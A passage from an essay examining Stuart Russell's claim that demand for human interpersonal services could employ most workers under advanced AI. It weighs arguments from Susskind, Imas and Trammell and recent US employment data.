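| Shared economic prosperity: a world economy ten times larger, whose gains reach most people | A global tax regime, better unemployment insurance | A few billionaires may own most assets; countries struggle to cooperate |
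| Realigned companies: large firms develop beneficial AI without holding too much power | New ownership structures, updated antitrust law | Digital markets concentrate wealth and power |
| Flexible labour markets: people move into new occupations | Retraining, stronger safety nets | Those who lose jobs are often the worst placed to take new ones |
| Human-centric AI: society decides against excessive automation | Taxes on automation where necessary | Developers can't easily tell which tools will replace workers; taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital |
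| Fulfilling jobs: machines do the dull and dangerous work | Stronger unions, more worker involvement on boards | Employers may use AI for surveillance and harsher targets |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing: UBI covers basic needs and people do unpaid work that matters to them | UBI, perhaps on condition of further education | Many people get their sense of purpose from a job |

The leisure camp had its own scenario, but Russell's economy of interpersonal services did not. The closest is "fulfilling jobs", which includes more human interaction but doesn't make it the main thing people sell. Several scenarios fit poorly with the project's own hypothesis. Flexible labour markets help only if there are new occupations that machines can't fill, and the human-centric AI scenario avoids the problem because some of the machines are never built. If almost nobody had paid work, only the first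 and last scenarios could still work roughly as described.

The economists seem to have contributed more caution than new ideas. According to Catenacci's summary, the report warns that the balance could shift from machines helping workers towards machines replacing them, and that excessive automation may already have begun. It suggests nudging technology towards tools that complement people. Russell told Radio Davos that the economists were mostly pessimistic, certainly those at the 2015 dinner, although many still believed in compensation effects.

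### Twins, redistribution and reserved professions

Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021 and devoted the third, in December, to the economy. A summary on a socialist website, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, reports that he used the paintbrush analogy again and expected AGI to push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment". He was blunter about inequality than in the book, saying he knew of no near-term solution "other than redistribution".

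Russell added a thought experiment in the Radio Davos interview and in the World Economic Forum's 2022 video *What is AI?*, which has much of the same material. If technology gave everyone on Earth a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing, he argues, nobody would keep their job. He concludes that something must be wrong with the old economic proof that technological unemployment is impossible.

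One twin per person wouldn't be enough to reach zero, because it would only double the workforce. The American labour force roughly doubled between 1960 and 2000, and employment doubled with it. Those new workers spent their wages. Unpaid twins would have none to spend, but whoever gained from their free labour would spend the gains. To reach zero, the twins must be cheap to copy without limit, as software is.

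The twins create another difficulty for Russell. A real twin would have the same nervous system as the original, would know how it feels to hit a thumb with a hammer, and could work as a therapist. Russell avoids this difficulty by saying that some areas will stay human, either because people don't want to automate them or because humans are "intrinsically better". He calls this a comparative advantage, though he means that people are better at the work, not that they give up less by doing it. Either way, the machines must lack the quality of a real twin that interpersonal services depend on.

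Russell was more guarded elsewhere in the interview than in the book. He acknowledged that Keynes had not imagined an economy of interpersonal services, only people living happily with "a lot of voluntary interactions". He also recognised that workers can't move freely into these jobs. Someone who has driven a truck for 25 years may lack the training, the aptitude or the wish to look after old people.

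Russell's language about UBI has hardened. In 2019 he took a middle view, and in 2021 he and Susskind reported one camp's view that UBI is an admission of failure. By December 2025 he was calling it that himself, according to a summary of The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). He objected that UBI leaves 99% of people with no economic role. He still expected therapists, coaches and carers to become more valuable, and now added that helping others gives people a sense of worth that consumption can't. But he said nobody could properly describe the society that would result. Kanchwala (2025), in *Massive Job Cut Claim*, quotes him from the same episode on the prospect of "80 percent unemployment".

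In January 2026 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that many modern jobs, including the interviewer's and his own, are "language in, language out", and that better AI makes them all vulnerable. The description also fits psychotherapy, coaching and tutoring fairly well, though he didn't apply it to them. He also predicted that shareholders at one company after another would eventually replace the chief executive with AI because competitors had already done so. That would hurt executive coaches, who are among the better-paid interpersonal workers.

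He now gives more weight to rules. Among other things, he would forbid AI ever to pose as a human. He proposes this as a safety measure, but Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that it would matter for jobs too, since customers who prefer human care can act on that preference only if they know whether they are talking to a human. He had suggested to Manyika that society might reserve interpersonal relationships for humans. In Handelsblatt he raised the possibility of reserving whole professions by law, and agreed with the interviewer that politicians would protect their own first. Such rules would be easier to enforce in a parliament than in private, where people confide in AI on their phones.

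## Economists on whether demand for human services can support most workers

Rules that let customers know who is human can't make them spend money. Economists have written much since 2019 about whether demand for human services could support most workers, but hardly any reply to Russell by name. Even Daniel Susskind, who led the World Economic Forum report with him, cites him in a later paper only on the scale of investment in AI and the problem of making machines act on human values.

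### Three reasons why paid work might survive

In his paper, Susskind gives three reasons why some paid work would remain under artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machines that can do all economically useful tasks more productively than people.

The producer who gives up the least by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if another producer is better at every task. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 1,000 invoices or walk 10 dogs, while a person can process 10 invoices or walk 2 dogs. The machine is better at both, but it forgoes processing 100 invoices for each dog it walks, while the person forgoes only 5, so it makes sense for the person to walk the dogs.

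The pay may be terrible, however. If the machine rents for 50 cents an hour and can walk a dog for 5 cents, a person can't charge more than that. Someone who walks two dogs an hour earns 10 cents. That is enough to have 200 invoices processed, twenty times as many as the person could process in an hour, so anything machines make in abundance is easy to afford. Housing is not, because machines can't make more land. Susskind stresses this weakness himself. In some of his own models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. Other economists have more hopeful models, but these depend on the economy continually creating new tasks that suit people.

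Susskind's next reason is that customers may prefer a human process even when a machine gets a better result. Some like hand-made furniture, and others enjoy watching people test their limits, which is why chess has thrived since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. People may also want empathy, where Susskind distinguishes understanding a feeling from sharing it. Machines can already understand some emotions better than people do, but he thinks they have made no progress in sharing them and won't unless someone builds a machine that is in some sense conscious. A dying patient who wants skilled help and also wants another being to feel their suffering still needs a human.

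Russell made much the same distinction when he said he wanted people who actually care. But Susskind warns that professionals often think clients value human contact when clients mainly want the result. Friendly cashiers and accountants didn't stop people from using self-service tills and tax software. Tastes can also change. Few patients would still insist on a human doctor if a machine's diagnoses were far better, and some people may come to prefer art because a machine made it.

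Finally, many people believe that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon. Susskind thinks a good enough machine could eventually change the mind of anyone except those who give no weight to results. Even if the belief holds, it probably protects few jobs, since a country needs only a limited number of judges. Russell's economy therefore depends mostly on customers' preference for humans, and Susskind doesn't estimate how many workers that preference could support.

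### Imas's relational sector

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks demand for human services could support many workers. By June 2026 he was also Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, so his employer has an interest in reassuring answers. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. This is broader than Russell's interpersonal services, because it includes objects such as hand-stitched suits. Imas regards artists and performers as a distraction. He told Lichtenberg, for *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (2026), that the typical workers he has in mind are nurses, teachers and baristas.

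Imas argues that AI makes goods and routine services cheaper, so households can buy the same things as before and have money left over. Their real incomes rise even if their pay doesn't. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on things that economists describe as having a high income elasticity. Imas expects many of these to be relational, so he expects jobs to move there too. Human services also become more expensive relative to goods, a problem that Baumol identified in teaching. Imas welcomes this effect because it means more spending goes to the workers whom machines haven't replaced.

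Something similar happened to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, although Americans eat at least as much. Food became cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and workers moved to factories and then to offices. The economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri built a model of such shifts that separates the effects of higher incomes from those of changing prices, and estimated that income accounts for over 75% of the movement between sectors.

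The growth of services is good evidence that richer people want different things, but much weaker evidence that they want humans, because only humans could provide most services during that period. Imas adds that the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, with much larger ratios for eating out, entertainment and education. These figures have the same problem, since a wealthy family that hires a maths tutor may want the tutor's company or may just want better marks.

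Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others would be unable to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid real money for art prints. They varied how much AI had supposedly been used to make each print and whether it was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas thinks people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

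An hour of a nurse's attention is exclusive too, since nobody else can have it. But choosing a nurse is very different from bidding on an art print, and the experiment doesn't measure how much more a patient would pay for a human than for an equally skilled machine. Imas told Patel that economists have no data on how consumer demand would respond. He wants surveys of how much extra people would pay to keep a human for one task in a service when all the others are automated.

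He argues only that labour's share of national income won't shrink to nothing, and he accepts that it may fall. He also accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb much of the new wealth. His argument requires the change to be slow enough for workers to move, and it works best for rich countries. A poorer country that lives by exporting manufactured goods could lose its customers to machines abroad, and its people would then have no extra income to spend on one another.

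Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans, about three in ten workers, in education, care, hospitality and similar services. These services would have to grow by more than half to employ most of the workforce, as Russell expects. Many of their workers also spend much of the day on tasks that machines could do, such as paperwork. Imas expects these jobs to become more relational as AI takes over the paperwork, so that a doctor spends the day talking to patients. This would protect doctors' jobs only if patients wanted much more time with them. Otherwise, fewer doctors could see all the patients.

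### Who can afford the services

How far spending shifts depends on what people do with the money they save. A hypothetical household spends 70 on goods and 30 on human services. If machines cut the cost of the same goods to 14, the household saves 56.

| What the household does with the 56 | Spending on services | Spending on goods |
|---|---|---|
| Spends a tenth of it on services | about 36 | about 64 |
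| Spends half of it on services | 58 | 42 |
| Buys more of everything in the old proportions | about 68 | about 32 |

Since the household still spends 100, these figures are also percentages. Services rise from 30% of its spending to 58% if half the savings go to them, but only to about 36% if a tenth does. Once goods are so cheap, services make up most of the cost of the old basket, so a household that buys more of everything spends about two-thirds of the savings on services. It can therefore reach the last row without any special preference for human services. It ends up near the first row only if it chooses to spend most of the savings on the cheaper goods or on new ones.

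All this assumes that the household still has 100 to spend. Suppose that 90 of it came from a job that a machine now does, and the other 10 from savings. With only 10 left, the household can't afford its old goods, which now cost 14. It stops buying services, so its hairdresser and its children's tutor lose income too. If it instead owned enough of the machines to receive 60, it could buy all its old goods and have 46 left, about 50% more than it used to spend on services.

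So the result depends on who owns the machines. The lost wages become the owners' profits, which create jobs only if the owners spend them on human labor. Imas thinks the economy would shrink only if the owners reached a fixed limit on what they wanted to buy and didn't invest the rest, which he finds very implausible. But an economy can grow without employing many people. If robots build robots, an owner who keeps reinvesting in them hires nobody. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who pays martial-arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares.

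Like Russell, Imas is uneasy about UBI, but his worry is that people who depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power. Under an alternative called universal basic capital, everyone would own shares and live partly on the returns, though it is hard to know in advance which companies' shares to give them. Like UBI, universal basic capital would give therapists and tutors customers who can pay.

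### Trammell's objections

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, discussed these questions with Imas on Patel's podcast in June 2026. He had already set out his own view in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), where he begins with the best case for human labour. Imagine that a person's satisfaction, u, depends on the amount of machine-made goods they have, K, and the amount of human services, L:

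u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Human services can add at most 1 to this person's satisfaction, while machine-made goods can add up to 10. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, which is 10e^(−K) for goods and e^(−L) for services. Spending on each is its price times its quantity. If L stays at 1, services take about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then people have so many goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, while human time is just as scarce as before.

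Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because inventions keep raising the 10. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend nearly all their remaining income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of American GDP. If intelligent machines design new products even faster, people may never run out of machine-made things to want.

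The time that human services take also limits demand for them. People could spend those hours on something else, and the hours become more valuable as machine-made experiences improve. Trammell argues that rich people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't ride with a human driver even for free. Human services will also compete for people's money with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented products.

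Imas and Trammell both rely on research by the economist Joachim Hubmer. He found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive products, which supports Imas's argument. But he also found that labour's share of income fell as the country got richer, because people put machines to more uses. Trammell concludes that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to how everyone will spend once they are rich, because there will be new things to buy by then.

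Imas replies that Trammell is asking about labour's share in the very long run, while he is asking which sectors will employ people in rich countries once goods are cheap. He also thinks singers are the wrong comparison, since many more people work in medicine and teaching, where spending has grown. But Trammell argues in his essay that nursing, teaching and haircuts have kept their workers because no machine could match human minds and hands, and that AGI would remove that protection. The past growth of these services therefore doesn't show whether they would still employ many people after AGI.

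In the discussion, Imas said his case depends on enough services becoming less valuable when a machine takes over. Otherwise, humans will lose their jobs as horses did. People who used horses cared only about the result, so an engine could replace the horse. Imas acknowledged the argument that people might get used to machines, but suggested that evolution could preserve a preference for humans, because people who have it are more likely to find a mate. Even if that is right, evolution works over many generations, and Russell expects the change within decades.

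For Russell's purposes, though, wages matter more than labour's share of income. That share is now roughly 60%. If it fell to 5% in an economy twelve times larger, total wages would be as high as they are today. Trammell says that in the simplest models, wages rise once machines can do everything people can, although he also thinks wages could fall to zero. So people could earn a reasonable living even if nearly all income went to the owners of machines, but inequality would be enormous.

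### Making a living from being liked

A drawback of even well-paid relational work is that people would have to earn their living partly by being good company. Willemyns, in *At least you’re likable*, compares this with "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of *Black Mirror*. Its characters rate every encounter out of five stars, and their scores determine their place in society, so everyone is sickly sweet all the time.

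Willemyns expects a less bleak outcome, with many separate rankings instead of a single score, because people mostly compete for status with others in their own field. A chef, for example, is unlikely to envy a senator. Within each field, however, a few stars could take most of the rewards. Social skills are also about as heritable as IQ, so the new economy might be no fairer than the old one.

The problem of stars is probably worse on screens than in person. An online performer can entertain millions at once, but a nurse can look after only a few patients, so there is work for many nurses. A reader commenting on the essay raises a more serious difficulty for Russell. Schools can teach knowledge to large numbers of people, but it is hard to imagine them teaching charisma on that scale. Russell would presumably answer that a science of well-being could make charm teachable. Until it does,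 displaced workers with little natural charm would struggle in his economy.

### Jobs in 2026

Mass unemployment has not arrived. Imas told Patel in June that any effect of AI on jobs is hard to see in the American data, except perhaps slower hiring of junior programmers. Radiology is the subject of a well-known failed forecast. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are and sign the reports.

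In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically. Russell was forecasting several decades ahead, so the absence of mass unemployment so far doesn't refute him.

American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that they cut 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, but only because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Some analysts took the November report as a sign of full employment, and others were alarmed.

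Care work has grown the most steadily. In early Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025, health care and social assistance added about 710,000 jobs while the whole economy added fewer than 600,000, so all other sectors together lost jobs. Health care added 17,000 jobs in November 2026, fewer than in previous months. Imas's mechanism does not explain much of this growth, because older people need more care whether or not goods have become cheaper, and public insurance pays for a lot of it.

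Judging by the 2025 figures, employment in private education hardly changed. But most American teachers work in public schools, where hiring depends more on government budgets than on what families would choose to buy.

Hospitality is a better test of what customers want, because they usually pay for it themselves and can easily go without. Imas opens his essay with Starbucks, which decided that it had automated too much and began to hire more baristas. Across leisure and hospitality, employers added about 190,000 jobs in 2025, but the monthly figures swung between gains and losses, and employers cut 31,000 jobs in November 2026. One month's losses prove little, but Imas's argument begins with rising real incomes, and American real hourly wages fell slightly in the year to November, because wages rose by only 3% while prices rose by 3.7%.
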